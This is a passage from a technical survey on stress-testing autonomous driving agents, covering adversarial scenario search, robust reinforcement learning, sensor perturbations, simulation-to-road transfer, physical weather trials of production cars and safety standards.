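| V2VNet | 443 | 587 | 53.1% | 15.9% |
| V2X-ViT | 416 | 756 | 54.6% | 43.8% |
| AttFusion | 412 | 935 | 54.9% | 43.3% |
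| F-Cooper | 1,210 | 1,844 | 46.0% | 39.5% |

Guided selection found between 32% and 165% more errors. Some of this increase may come from busier scenes, where there are more vehicles to miss. But average precision, which doesn't rise or fall simply because there are more vehicles, was also lower for all six models, so the selected scenes were harder. The two measures rank the models differently, with V2VNet showing the smallest increase in errors but by far the largest loss of precision.

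Guo and colleagues then retrained the models on the scenes they had found. On other recordings altered with the same seven operators, misleading cooperation errors fell by 26% to 76%, and average precision rose by 4 to 11 points. They did not compare this with retraining on randomly selected scenes, so the benefit may come from training on altered data in general rather than from the guided selection.

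### Choosing partners and positions in V2XP-ASG

The attack in *V2XP-ASG* (Xiang, Xu and colleagues, 2022) changes the vehicles' positions and which of them share data in single CARLA scenes. It leaves sensors and messages intact. The targets were again LiDAR perception models.

The first stage chooses the ego vehicle's two partners, which can be vehicles or roadside units. A trained perception model weights each candidate by how much its data contribute. The search randomly draws three pairs, favoring candidates with low weights, and keeps the pair that gives the worst detection.

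The second stage moves three vehicles by up to 2.5 m along each axis and turns them by up to 45°, excluding positions in which vehicles would collide. For each proposed arrangement, CARLA simulates new LiDAR data and the program measures detection accuracy. Xiang and colleagues compared three ways of choosing proposals. Random search ignores earlier results. A genetic algorithm makes new proposals from the most harmful ones so far. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to all earlier results and uses it to choose the next proposal.

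| Change to the scene | Average precision of AttFuse |
|---|---|
| None | 74.6% |
| Partners only | 66.5% |
| Positions only, random search | 60.4% |
| Positions only, genetic algorithm | 46.8% |
| Positions only, Bayesian optimisation | 44.4% |
| Partners and positions, Bayesian optimisation | 40.5% |

Random search found less than half the loss that Bayesian optimisation found, so a tester who relied on random search would have greatly overestimated the model's robustness. The effects of the two kinds of change partly overlapped, causing losses of 8.1 and 30.2 points separately and 34.1 points together.

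Many of the scenes were also hard for other models. AttFuse scored about 48% on scenes that the search had found for two other models, compared with 40.5% on scenes found for AttFuse itself, so weaknesses specific to one network explain only part of the loss. The search may have missed worse scenes because it chooses the partners before it moves any vehicle. Two partners that do little harm in the original scene might do the most harm after the vehicles have moved.

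### Robust reinforcement learning as a two-player game

Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. In robust reinforcement learning, an adversary learns at the same time. The usual form is

max over π, min over ν, of E[Σ γᵗ rₜ],

where π is the driving policy, ν is the adversary's policy, rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ is a factor just below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. This is a zero-sum game, because the adversary gains exactly what the driver loses. Training a policy against such an opponent is called adversarial training. The snow study of Jalal Aghdasian and colleagues used a version in which the adversary altered the car's commands.

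Fan, Wei and colleagues (2025) argue in *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* that a zero-sum adversary may learn to lower the driver's reward without causing a crash. In their reward function, the driver earns up to 1 point per step for speed and loses 1 point for a collision. Over a 30-step episode, an adversary could take away up to 30 points by making the car stand still, but only about 1 by causing a collision near the end. They therefore reward the adversary only for collisions, which makes the game general-sum.

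### An adversary in another car

Sharif and Marijan used another car as the adversary, limited only by what a car can do. They built their experiment on Palanisamy's MACAD-Gym, at a T-intersection in CARLA. They trained one adversary with a reward for collisions and for leaving the road, and another with a reward only for leaving the road. The table gives the rate (0 to 1) at which the two learned policies under test collided with cars, averaged over 50 episodes.

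| Condition | First car | Second car |
|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Adversary rewarded for collisions | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| The same adversary, after retraining the cars against it | 0.26 | 0.39 |
| Adversary rewarded for leaving the road | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| The same adversary, after retraining the cars against it | 0.08 | 0.07 |

The adversary with no reward for collisions caused more of them than the collision-seeking adversary did, so a tester who had tried only the collision-seeking one would have underestimated the danger. Training also stabilized sooner for the adversary with no collision reward, while the collision-seeking adversary's reward fluctuated throughout its 101 training episodes.

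Retraining against the road-leaving adversary greatly reduced collisions, but retraining against the collision-seeking one increased them. Sharif and Marijan suggest that the cars could not learn to avoid an opponent that deliberately crashed into them. Adversarial training can thus make a policy worse if the policy has no way to succeed against the opponent.

These experiments lack two controls. The runs without an adversary had no third car, so some of the extra collisions may come from heavier traffic. Runs with an ordinary driver in the third car would have shown how many. The retrained cars also had 306 more training episodes than the originals, so some of their improvement may come from the longer training alone.

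### Optimised and random observation noise

Fan and colleagues tested learned policies in SUMO on a left turn across oncoming traffic. The policy receives the car's speed and heading, plus the distance, direction and speed of the six nearest vehicles, and sets the car's acceleration. At each step, the adversary receives the true observation and chooses a target acceleration for the car. A white-box method then takes 50 small gradient steps to find a change in the readings that brings the policy's output close to this target, without changing any reading by more than ε.

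The new method, IGCARL, trains the driver against this adversary. It constrains the driver's choices to carry a low risk of collision when the readings are correct and to change little when the readings are disturbed. The table shows the share of successful turns over 200 episodes.

| Policy | No attack | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.03 | ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, ordinary training | 100% | 41.3% | 3.5% | 1.0% |
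| SAC, ordinary training | 100% | 99.2% | 35.4% | 6.5% |
| FNI, training with safety rules | 100% | 90.4% | 50.3% | 7.0% |
| DARRL, earlier adversarial training | 98.5% | 97.4% | 57.3% | 68.2% |
| IGCARL | 100% | 96.0% | 74.5% | 87.2% |

PPO and SAC performed equally well without an attack but very differently at ε = 0.01, so ordinary test results did not predict robustness. The abstract's claim that IGCARL raises the success rate "by at least 27.9%" refers to the relative gain over DARRL at ε = 0.05, which is 19 percentage points in absolute terms. At ε = 0.01, IGCARL did slightly worse than DARRL. IGCARL also had an advantage because it had trained against the kind of adversary used in the test. Fan and colleagues do not give a unit for ε, so the size of the attack cannot be converted to metres or metres per second.

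Both adversarially trained policies did better at ε = 0.05 than at 0.03. A perfect adversary could not produce this result against a fixed policy, because the larger budget includes every attack that the smaller one allows. Either Fan and colleagues trained the policies separately for each budget, or the search at 0.05 missed some attacks. In the second case, 87.2% overstates IGCARL's robustness.

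Fan and colleagues also added random noise, but reported only how much it changed the acceleration command, not collisions. IGCARL's command changed by no more than 0.15, while DARRL's occasionally changed by more than 0.2. The random noise was weaker than the optimised perturbation. Its total length across all readings was 0.05, whereas the adversary could change every reading by 0.05. If the observation has 20 numbers, the adversary's perturbation could reach a length of 0.05 × √20 = 0.22, over four times as much. A fair comparison would use the same limit for both and count collisions in each.

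Small tests of sensitivity can mislead. In another check, Fan and colleagues shifted five observations slightly along the gradient and at right angles to it. Among the policies other than IGCARL, TD3 changed its commands least, yet it succeeded in only 5.3% of turns under the full adversary at ε = 0.05.

### How often and how strongly to attack

Sahu and colleagues varied both the strength of an attack and the interval between attacked frames. They tested two learned policies in closed loop in CARLA, Transfuser and Interfuser, which combine cameras with LiDAR. The attacks altered only the camera images:

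- Blur imitates sound waves that disturb a camera's image stabiliser.
- Ghost objects are small changes to the pixels that make object detectors report things that are not there. The budget ε limits the change to each pixel.
- Coloured stripes imitate electromagnetic interference in the camera's circuits.

The attacker could not query the driving policy. The simulation ran at 20 steps per second, and the attacker targeted every frame, every fourth frame or every eleventh frame. Without an attack, Transfuser's driving score was 100 and Interfuser's was 74.2.

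| Attack | Transfuser: every frame | Every 4th | Every 11th | Interfuser: every frame | Every 4th | Every 11th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | 0.1 | 18.0 | 36.0 | 1.5 | 26.1 | 70.0 |
| Ghost objects, ε = 4 | 23.4 | 1.1 | 60.0 | 70.0 | 70.0 | 42.0 |
| Ghost objects, ε = 8 | 5.4 | 21.6 | 60.0 | 50.0 | 35.0 | 42.0 |
| Stripes, low | 13.0 | 13.0 | 60.0 | 70.0 | 100 | 60.0 |
| Stripes, medium | 69.9 | 100 | 21.6 | 100 | 42.0 | 70.0 |
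| Stripes, high | 0.3 | 100 | 21.6 | 60.0 | 12.6 | 100 |

Only blur became steadily more harmful as it became more frequent. For the other attacks, Sahu and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on whether the disturbance covers something important at a critical moment. Chance could also explain the results, because all the scores come from one 1,130 m route, apparently with one run per setting. Under the older scoring rules, hitting one vehicle or running one red light takes 30 to 40 points off a perfect score, so many of the differences in the table amount to one or two such events.

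Interfuser's results support this caution. Three of the attacks raised its score to 100, because without an attack it drove so slowly that it ran out of time. Runs with several seeds would show whether stripes change how it drives. The near-zero scores under constant blur are more convincing, since both policies left their lane and got stuck.

The attack intervals were also fixed in advance. An adversary limited to one frame in eleven on average could instead attack many frames in a row on the approach to a junction. The scores in the "every 11th" columns are therefore not an upper bound on the harm such an attacker could do.

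### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely failure, whereas a search for any failure may return one that requires a very unlikely series of events. Researchers developed the method for an aircraft collision-avoidance system and later applied it to cars.

The method needs a probability for every disturbance, such as a sensor error of a given size or a pedestrian's sudden change of speed. At each step, the adversary chooses a disturbance and receives the logarithm of its probability as a reward, so rarer disturbances reduce the total reward more. If the run ends without a crash, the adversary also receives a large penalty, which is often smaller after a near miss to guide the search toward crashes. When the disturbances are independent, the logarithms add up to the logarithm of the whole sequence's probability. The sequence with the highest total reward is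 therefore the most likely one that ends in a crash.

Suppose an agent averages its last six distance readings and crashes if the average is wrong by 1 m. Each reading has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1 m, so an error of x metres adds x²/2 to the negative log-likelihood of the sequence. One error of 6 m adds 18, while six errors of 1 m add 3 in total. The six small errors are therefore e¹⁵, or about 3 million, times as likely as the single large one, although both cause the same crash. An adversary with a limit on the number of changed readings would choose the large error.

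The search result depends on the probabilities that the tester supplies. If the tester models message losses as independent, the search will avoid long outages because it heavily penalizes such improbable events. If the tester models losses as occurring in bursts, the search may choose a long outage first.

The probability of the most likely crash is also not the overall failure rate, which is the sum of the probabilities of all possible crashes. The most likely crash may be one the agent could not have prevented, such as another car driving into it while it waits at a red light. The tester can exclude such cases by changing the definition of failure. Sharif and Marijan mention an extension of earlier stress tests on cars that adds terms to the adversary's reward to widen the search.

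### Three survivable faults and one crash

Combinations matter even when each fault acts in a simple way. Suppose the ego vehicle, travelling at v = 20 m/s, first learns of a stationary obstacle at a distance D. It begins to brake after an additional delay τ, so to stop in time it needs

vτ + v² / (2μg) ≤ D.

At first, D is 80 m, μ is 0.8 and there is no added delay. Fog then lowers D to 60 m, a wet road lowers μ to 0.4, and slow messages or computing add a delay of 0.5 s.

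| Faults | Distance needed | Distance available | Distance left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.5 m | 80 m | 54.5 m |
| Fog | 25.5 m | 60 m | 34.5 m |
| Wet road | 51.0 m | 80 m | 29.0 m |
| Delay | 35.5 m | 80 m | 44.5 m |
| Fog and wet road | 51.0 m | 60 m | 9.0 m |
| Fog and delay | 35.5 m | 60 m | 24.5 m |
| Wet road and delay | 61.0 m | 80 m | 19.0 m |
| All three | 61.0 m | 60 m | −1.0 m |

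The car avoids a collision with each fault alone and with every pair, but with all three it hits the obstacle at 2.8 m/s. Fog uses up 20 m of the original 54.5 m margin, the wet road 25.5 m and the delay 10 m. In this case the losses simply add up, without amplifying one another, to 55.5 m, which is 1 m more than the margin.

A tester who records the distance left can predict the crash in the eighth row from the first four rows. Recording only "crash" or "no crash" would give the same result for the first seven rows and no warning of the eighth. A search can also use the distance left, adding the wet road first because it reduces that distance most, then the fog, then the delay. For a learned agent, the reductions may not simply add up, since the agent might slow down in fog or brake too gently on a wet road. Their sum is still a good guide to which combination to run next.

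Random sampling could easily miss a crash that occurs only when three faults coincide. If each fault occurs independently in 5% of runs, all three coincide in an average of one run in 8,000, and 300 runs have a 4% chance of including such a case. But two of the faults can share a cause, as when heavy rain reduces both visibility and grip. If those two always occur together, in 5% of runs, and the third remains independent, all three coincide in an average of one run in 400, and the chance that 300 runs include such a case rises to 53%.

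The tester can also run a rare combination of faults deliberately and weight the result by how often that combination occurs. If three independent faults occur together in about 1 in 8,000 runs, and the agent crashes in all 300 deliberate runs with them, the combination adds about 1/8,000 to the overall failure rate.

### How the number of runs grows

With k kinds of disturbance at L severities each, counting "off" as one severity, there are Lᵏ combinations. Three disturbances at five severities give 125 combinations, and six give 15,625. Testing each of the latter 300 times would require almost 4.7 million runs, which would take about nine years on one computer at one minute per run.

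Testing only small combinations takes far fewer settings. With six disturbances at five severities, counting "off" as one of the five, there are 24 settings with one active disturbance, 240 with two and 1,280 with three. Covering several pairs in each run reduces the number further. A suitable table of 25 settings includes every pair of severities for every two disturbances, and one of 125 settings includes every triple.

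Such a table can still miss a crash that requires one more fault than it covers. In the stopping example, four runs cover every pair of settings: no faults, wet road with delay, fog with delay, and fog with wet road. The car stops in time in all four, so the test misses the crash that occurs when all three faults are combined.

A search reduces the number of runs by concentrating them where earlier results were worst. It cannot guarantee that the untested combinations are safe. It also doesn't directly produce a failure rate, because the search is designed to favor bad conditions. If 40% of the runs in a search end in a crash, that figure depends more on how the search selected conditions than on the agent.

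### Failures that could not happen on a road

Engineers often object that a search finds failures that would never occur. One reason is that the limits set on perturbations can allow unrealistic cases. Fan and colleagues' adversary can change a neighbouring car's distance and speed independently, so successive readings may describe impossible motion. Xiang and colleagues exclude positions in which vehicles collide, but they still allow a car to be turned by 45° in its lane, a position that no driver may ever reach. A failure that depends on such details could disappear once the tester adds a tracker or a realistic model of motion.

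The objection is weaker when the disturbance comes from a deliberate attacker, such as someone who waits for the worst moment to jam the V2X link. The tester should then ask whether the attacker has the necessary equipment and access and can time the attack. The probability that a disturbance occurs naturally matters more for weather and sensor noise.

The tester can check each failure before engineers spend time on it:

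1. Replay it with several seeds, since a crash that occurs only once may be due to the simulator's own randomness.
2. Check that the disturbance obeys the laws of motion and is consistent across the sensors and the road.
3. Run a reference controller that knows the true state, as in the friction tests, to find out whether the crash was avoidable.
4. Vary the conditions slightly and count how many of the nearby cases also fail.

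In the stopping example, about two thirds of cases still end in a collision when D, μ and τ each vary at random by up to 5% around their values with all three faults. An isolated failure would disappear in nearly all of these cases, so this one is not a coincidence of exact values, even though a car travelling at 19.8 m/s would just avoid the crash.

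## How far simulated results hold on real vehicles

A crash that recurs in every simulator replay may not occur on a real road, and an agent may pass in simulation but fail on the road. Checking this requires applying the same perturbations to a real vehicle, which few researchers have done. In *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026) applied 72 perturbations, 41 to camera images and 31 to LiDAR data. They compared the effects on recordings with those on a full-size Volkswagen Passat driving along a public street.

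### A learned and an engineered system on one street

The street is 450 m long and has three curves, no lane markings and no intersections. Parked cars take up part of the right-hand lane, so the Passat has to steer around them. For the perturbation tests, the car drove at a constant 20 km/h on shortened versions of this route.

The camera system is a small learned policy modelled on DAVE-2, the steering network that an earlier benchmark tested in the Udacity and Donkey Car simulators. Five layers extract patterns from the image, and three more turn them into a steering command. The network does not control speed. It learned from 292,000 images recorded in 150 drives along the same street.

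The LiDAR results do not concern a learned policy, because the LiDAR system, Autoware Mini, is engineered. It removes the ground points, groups the rest into clusters and draws a box around each cluster. A planner uses these boxes and a stored map to find a path past the parked cars, and a controller steers along it.

Each perturbation went through up to three stages:

1. The researchers applied it to a 128-second recording and compared the system's output with its output on the clean recording.
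2. They replayed recorded data on the Passat's own computers and measured how long the perturbation took to compute.
3. If it was fast enough, they inserted it between the live sensors and the driving software while the car drove.

The third stage used a real car on a real street, but a program still generated the snow and the noise. None of the stages used a driving simulator, so the study compares open-loop tests with closed-loop ones and gives only indirect evidence about whether simulator results hold on a road.

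### Small errors on recordings, failures on the street

For the camera system, Lambertenghi and colleagues measured how much each perturbation changed the steering command on the recording. The table shows the error for each perturbation at the worst of the five severities, converted from their mean squared error to a typical error in degrees at the steering wheel.

| Camera perturbation | Typical steering error on the recording | Result on the street |
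|---|---|---|
| High-pass filter | 18° | Collision after 96% of the route at the highest severity |
| Pixelation | 36° | Oversteered after 72% of the route at the highest severity |
| Glass blur | 41° | Oversteered at the three highest severities |
| JPEG compression | 49° | Oversteered at the three highest severities |
| Image reduced to outlines | 52° | Completed at the highest severity |
| Histogram equalization | 65° | Completed at the highest severity |
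| Raindrops | 79° | Completed at the highest severity |
| Snowflakes | 138° | Steered too erratically to start, except at the lowest severity |

Of the 36 camera perturbations tested on the street, 15 caused a failure at one or more severities. The snowflakes were the worst case both on the recording and on the street. Mid-range errors on the recording were misleading, since the car failed under four perturbations with errors below 50° and completed the route under three with larger errors.

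The LiDAR system's score on recordings was the share of objects in the clean data that the system still detected. The paper's text and table appear to number the severities in opposite orders, so the next table gives only how many of the three severities led to a failure.

| LiDAR perturbation | Detections kept on the recording, average | Severities with a failure on the street |
|---|---|---|
| Narrower field of view | 38% | 2 of 3 |
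| Points thinned at random | 74% | None |
| Fewer laser beams | 75% | 2 of 3 |
| Impulse noise on all points | 96% | 3 of 3 |
| Uniform noise on detected objects only | 97% | 3 of 3 |

Impulse noise made the LiDAR system fail every time, though it did not stop the camera system even at its highest severity. Of the 20 LiDAR perturbations tested on the street, 16 caused a failure, usually a collision. Lambertenghi and colleagues saw vehicles briefly disappear from the detections and then reappear, and suggest that this kept the planner from settling on a path. A scan arrives every 0.2 s, so the car travels 1.1 m for each scan in which an obstacle is missing. Another possible explanation is that noise created false obstacles. Noise can produce clusters of points where the road is empty, and a planner that swerves to avoid them can hit a real obstacle. The share of detections kept does not count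 these false objects.

The researchers also correlated the two sets of results using Spearman's coefficient, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated. The coefficient between steering error on the recording and failure on the street was 0.56. For LiDAR, the coefficient between lost detections and failure was 0.40, while the error in the objects' positions had no clear relation to failure. A tester could therefore use recordings to choose which perturbations to test on the street first, but not to conclude that the rest are harmless.

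None of the five camera settings with the largest error on the recording was among the five with the highest failure rate. This is weaker evidence than it seems because the study counts only 119 runs on the street, about one for each setting. Most failure rates can therefore only be 0% or 100%, dozens of settings tie for the highest rate, and some passes and failures may be due to chance. The order of testing also adds uncertainty. The team began at the highest severity and moved to a lower one only after a failure, which saves driving time but assumes that a system that passes at one severity would also pass at every lower one.

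The street results can be roughly compared with simulation because the earlier benchmark used the same library of camera perturbations on DAVE-2. Impulse noise rarely made DAVE-2 fail in simulation and caused no failure on the street. Snow often made it fail in Udacity but rarely in Donkey Car, and the Passat completed its route under snow at the highest severity. A tester who had used only Udacity would have expected snow to cause a serious problem on the street. The networks and roads differed, so this does not prove that Donkey Car is the better simulator, but it is a good reason to repeat important results in a second simulator.

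### Perturbations that have to run in real time

A perturbation on a moving car must finish before the next measurement arrives, which leaves 33 ms for an image and 200 ms for a LiDAR scan. On average, 36 of the 41 camera perturbations and 25 of the 31 LiDAR perturbations met this limit. Only the 20 LiDAR perturbations that met it at every severity were tested on the street.

The most physically detailed weather models were among those that ran too slowly. Two snow models needed 22 and 36 s per scan, and two fog models needed 0.44 and 0.57 s. The text describes a third snow model as fast enough, but its measured average is 0.87 s. Lambertenghi and colleagues replaced the slow models with quick approximations, which delete each point with a probability that depends on its distance and add false points near the sensor. For fog they used the formula exp(−αd), which was inaccurate in the earlier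 comparison of fog models.

The quick fog model removed 23% of detections on the recording, compared with 5% and 12% for the slower models, and the car failed at all three severities. The paper counts the stronger effect in favour of the approximations, but harsher fog is not necessarily more realistic, and these failures may reflect the formula more than driving in fog. A simulator in synchronous mode does not need such quick approximations, because it can wait half a minute for a better snow model. Testers therefore have to give up some realism in either the weather, by testing on the street, or the car, by testing in the simulator.

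### Fine-tuning on perturbed images

In the last part of the study, Lambertenghi and colleagues tested in real weather. They made one perturbed copy of each training image, choosing the perturbation and severity at random, and fine-tuned the steering network on the originals and copies. They then drove the original and fine-tuned networks along the full route, alternating between them so that changes in light would affect both.

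| Condition | Original network, routes completed | Fine-tuned network, routes completed |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Wet road | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Mud on the windscreen | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Low sun | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Raindrops on the windscreen | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

In the four difficult conditions, the original network completed one of 12 runs and the fine-tuned network completed all 12. A difference this large is very unlikely to be due to chance. However, even if the runs were independent, 12 completed runs would only put the fine-tuned network's failure rate below about 22% at 95% confidence. In normal conditions, the fine-tuned network's average sideways error was also 14% smaller than the original's.

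This is stronger evidence than a test with the same artificial perturbations, because real mud and sunlight do not match the program's patterns. However, the fine-tuned network also trained on about twice as many images. A third network, trained with the same number of extra clean images, would have shown how much of the gain came from the perturbations.

The original network was also tested with both artificial and real disturbances. It completed the shorter route with artificial raindrops at the highest severity, but with real drops on the windscreen it failed in all three runs, after 35% to 61% of the full route. The results for sun glare agreed, as the network failed at the three highest artificial severities and in all three real runs. The comparison is inexact because the full route was longer. Even so, a tester who relied on the artificial raindrops would have approved a network that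 failed on this street with real ones.

The wet road probably caused trouble because of how it looked. At 5.6 m/s the car needs about 2 m to stop on dry asphalt and 3 m at a friction coefficient of 0.5, so the loss of grip hardly matters. At 20 m/s the same drop in friction adds 15 m to the stopping distance.

### Limits of the Passat study

All the tests took place on one street, and the failures clustered at the start, at the bends and near particular parked cars. The ranking of perturbations could change on a street with different bends, just as the collision counts of Gaber and colleagues might change in a second traffic scenario. The team also trained the steering network on this street, in autumn, and tested it in winter with different cars parked along the kerb. These differences make simple memorization less likely, but they do not show that the network could drive anywhere else.

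The test ran at a constant 20 km/h, which is too slow to reveal some dangers. The ego vehicle travels 1.1 m between two LiDAR scans at that speed, but 4 m at 20 m/s (72 km/h). Because the speed was fixed, the test also could not show whether an agent slows down when it sees poorly, which may be the most useful response to fog.

Both systems drove without V2X messages, so the study provides no evidence about lost, late or false messages, or about shared perception. A larger learned policy, with several cameras and control of the brakes, might also react quite differently from a network that only steers.

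### Five causes of a gap between simulation and road

The artificial raindrops are one example of a sensor model error. Such errors can also have the opposite effect, as when a fog program deletes too many points. The undisturbed images matter too, because an agent that already struggles with rendered scenery may have little margin left when the tester adds rain.

Errors in the simulator's tyre and vehicle model make the real car respond differently from the simulated one, even when the agent decides correctly. *Simulation to Scaled City* (2018), an early study of moving learned policies from a simulator to small robotic cars, lists friction, sensor delays and actuation (how the motors carry out commands) among the dynamics that the physical cars introduce. If the simulated brakes reach full force immediately but the real ones build it up steadily over 0.3 s, the real car needs about 3 m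 more to stop from 20 m/s. An agent that stops 2 m before an obstacle in the simulator would hit it on the road.

The results of V2X tests also depend on the radio model. In the simulation by Nagy and colleagues, a signal is 39 dB above the noise after 100 m of free space. If a receiver needs 10 dB, the message gets through at up to 2.8 km. A building that weakens the signal by 30 dB would reduce this range to about 90 m, which the ego vehicle covers in 4.5 s. In a model without buildings, the warning would therefore arrive far too early. In a model that blocks every signal behind a building, it can arrive too late, because real signals can reflect off other walls and travel around the corner. The intention-sharing test by Gupta and colleagues used real radios and a real car, but only on a 230 m lane.

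Other road users can also distort the result, especially if they follow a fixed script. Suppose the ego vehicle slows in fog from 20 to 10 m/s, at 4 m/s², and a scripted car 30 m behind continues at 20 m/s. The scripted car hits it after 4.25 s. Most human drivers would have braked by then, so this is probably a false failure. If scripted cars always give way, an agent that forces its way into traffic passes a test it should fail. An agent that brakes for no reason also passes wrongly if the simulated drivers behind it react perfectly and so never hit it.

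Finally, an agent can do well in a simulated test because it trained on the same perturbations. If the same rain program was used in training, the agent may have learned to ignore streaks of one length and angle without getting any better in real rain. IGCARL, the left-turn policy of Fan and colleagues, was likewise tested against an adversary it had trained against. Testers can leave one type of perturbation out of training and test with that, or wait for real bad weather, as the Passat team did.

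These causes can occur together, and their effects can cancel out. A simulator with too much fog and too much grip might predict the right number of crashes in one scenario, but would then be wrong in the next. It is better to check each part of the simulator separately against measurements of the number of LiDAR points on a car, the stopping distance and the share of messages received.

### Adversarially trained policies on a scaled test track

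*Simulation to Scaled City* reports an early success in transferring a policy learned in simulation, without further training, to robotic cars in the University of Delaware's scaled smart city, a miniature road network. The researchers had added random noise to the policy's observations and actions in the simulator so that it would not depend on exact values.

Chalaki, Beaver and colleagues (2019), in *Zero-Shot Autonomous Vehicle Policy Transfer*, replaced the random noise with an adversary. In the simulator, a second policy learned to lower the cars' total reward by disturbing their inputs and outputs, while the cars learned to coordinate at a roundabout. The team then ran the cars' policy in the scaled city without retraining it. It behaved as it had in simulation and achieved shorter travel times than human drivers and policies trained without an adversary. It also did considerably better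 there than policies trained with Gaussian noise.

Training against the adversary made the policy more tolerant of errors in general. This helped with errors nobody had modelled, so the adversary did not have to imitate friction, delay or any other real difference between the simulator and the track. The perturbed images in the Passat study seem to have had a similar effect.

After the transfer, however, Chalaki and colleagues tested the policy only against the ordinary mismatch between simulator and track, and they mainly measured travel time. We cannot infer from their results how often such a policy would crash in fog, on ice or after false messages, and a small robotic car lacks the mass and speed that make those conditions dangerous.

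More recent platforms connect simulated attacks to full-size cars. *METADV* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a platform that links CARLA to physical vehicles, including several production models, and offers 23 digital attacks on sensor data and 10 attacks that use camouflage on objects. The paper does not report how many simulated failures recurred on a physical vehicle.

### Production cars in artificial fog and rain

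A physical weather test does not depend on an accurate weather model, because real droplets reach the car's sensors. In spring 2026, the German automobile club ADAC tested the emergency brakes of six production cars in a weather hall in Roding, Bavaria. Auto-Medienportal's *ADAC testet Assistenzsysteme im Regen und Nebel* describes fog and rain of several intensities and, in one case, a lamp that imitated low sun through the fog. The cars approached either a stationary vehicle target or a crossing pedestrian dummy at 30 km/h. According to Interia's *Ważny system zawodzi przy złej pogodzie*, each car repeated each scenario up to three times, and two matching results were enough.

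No car passed every scenario. Interia gives these overall scores, with the sensors that the press reports name:

| Car | Sensors | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Mercedes CLA | Camera, radar | 92% |
| Nio EL6 | Camera, radar, LiDAR | 88% |
| Tesla Model Y | Cameras | 78% |
| Subaru Impreza | Stereo camera | 77% |
| VW T-Roc | – | 65% |
| BYD Seal | Camera, radar | 38% |

Dense fog was the hardest condition. The Nio, the only car with LiDAR, reacted too little or not at all when visibility fell below 20 m. The LiDAR fog model used earlier would have predicted a better result. At 20 m visibility, and with the same assumed range of 120 m in clear air, the sensor should detect a car at about 14 m. A car travelling at 30 km/h needs 7 m to stop on a wet floor with a friction coefficient of 0.5, which leaves 0.85 s to react. The comparison is rough because the fog may have been denser than assumed and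 the real sensor may have a different range. The Nio's software may also have ignored weak detections to avoid braking unnecessarily, and a simulation of the sensor alone would miss that kind of failure.

The Mercedes stopped in dense fog, but in light fog and rain it once began to brake for the pedestrian and then released the brakes. A test that counted only detections would have recorded this as a success.

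The trial also tested whether the cars could detect conditions their systems could not handle. The Subaru warned the driver of poor visibility and switched its system off, which ADAC considered exemplary, according to Interia. The BYD hardly reacted in heavy rain and dense fog and gave no warning. This difference also matters for driving agents, but an agent without a human driver has to slow down or find a safe place to stop instead of switching itself off.

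The trial tested driver-assistance functions, not driving agents, and did not separate the learned parts of their software from the engineered ones. It covered two simple situations at low speed and did not include V2X. Its results are therefore not a failure rate for automated driving, but they are physical outcomes that a simulator of the same hall and cars should be able to reproduce.

A physical test can reveal a cause of failure that is missing from the list of perturbations. *ADAC Studie zeigt gefährliche Sicherheitslücke bei Notbremsassistenten* (2026) reports on a later ADAC trial, also with six cars, in which emergency brakes failed to respond properly to people in reflective work clothes and children's clothing. None of the 72 perturbations in the Passat study represents reflective clothing, which is meant to make people easier to see.

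### Waymo's account of its winter testing

Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, combines simulation with physical tests. The company's own account, *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025), describes driving on public roads in snowy regions, testing on closed courses where cars lose traction on ice, and simulating rare events such as heavy snow in New Orleans. Waymo claims that its software distinguishes snow, slush, ice and normal road surface, and adjusts speed, acceleration and braking when it detects less traction. It also says that each car shares its weather data with the rest of the fleet in the city.

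If this is accurate, the cars slow down for slippery surfaces, which the learned policies in SceneFactory-3D did not do. But the post contains no crash rates, stopping distances or comparison of simulated with measured results, so an outsider cannot check the claim. The "tens of thousands of miles" it mentions in snow would also be a small sample, since even 50,000 miles without a crash would only put the crash rate below about one in 17,000 miles.

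*Exiting the Simulation* (Chakra, 2022) cites an estimate that automated cars would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and perhaps hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their safety. No company can do this through road driving alone, so simulation has to supply part of the evidence, and regulators have to decide when to accept it.

### What standards ask of a simulation

The main standard for this kind of failure is ISO 21448, "Safety of the intended functionality", published in 2022. It covers hazards that arise even though no component has broken, such as when a working camera cannot recognize a car in fog. Developers have to look for the conditions that trigger such hazards, including unknown ones, and argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. Simulation is one of the methods they may use. A separate cybersecurity standard, ISO/SAE 21434, covers deliberate attacks, so a test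 programme with both icy roads and forged V2X messages needs two safety arguments.

The European Union's 2022 rules for approving fully automated vehicles, Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, require manufacturers that submit simulated results to show that their simulation tools are credible. This includes stating the models' assumptions and limits, documenting the input data, checking the software for errors and comparing its results with physical tests. United Nations guidelines on testing automated vehicles include similar criteria, as well as whether the simulation is fit for its particular purpose. For example, predicting braking well on dry asphalt does not make a simulator credible for LiDAR in snow.

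Consumer tests are also moving towards more varied conditions. In 2026, Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates the safety of new cars, added "robustness layers". *Effect of the Robustness Layers Defined by Euro NCAP*, by Perez, Aparicio and colleagues, describes these as controlled variation in the test scenarios. For bad weather, however, Interia reports that Euro NCAP relies on manufacturers' data instead of running its own tests. ADAC gave this as a reason for its trial.

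Most of the simulation studies discussed so far would not meet the European requirement, because they do not compare their disturbance with a physical measurement. The comparison is not difficult in simple cases. Suppose the simulated ego vehicle stops from 20 m/s in 51 m on a wet road, but the real car averages 56 m in repeated braking tests. The simulated stopping distance is then 5 m too short, so a simulated pass with less than 5 m to spare should not count.

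In the earlier example, the car had 9 m left in fog on a wet road. The correction would reduce that margin to 4 m, so the result would still be a pass. With the delay added, the car was 1 m short, and the correction would make it 6 m short. The tester would also have to measure the real delay and the distance at which the real sensors detect an obstacle in fog. Overestimating that distance by 5 m would be enough to turn the remaining pass into a crash.
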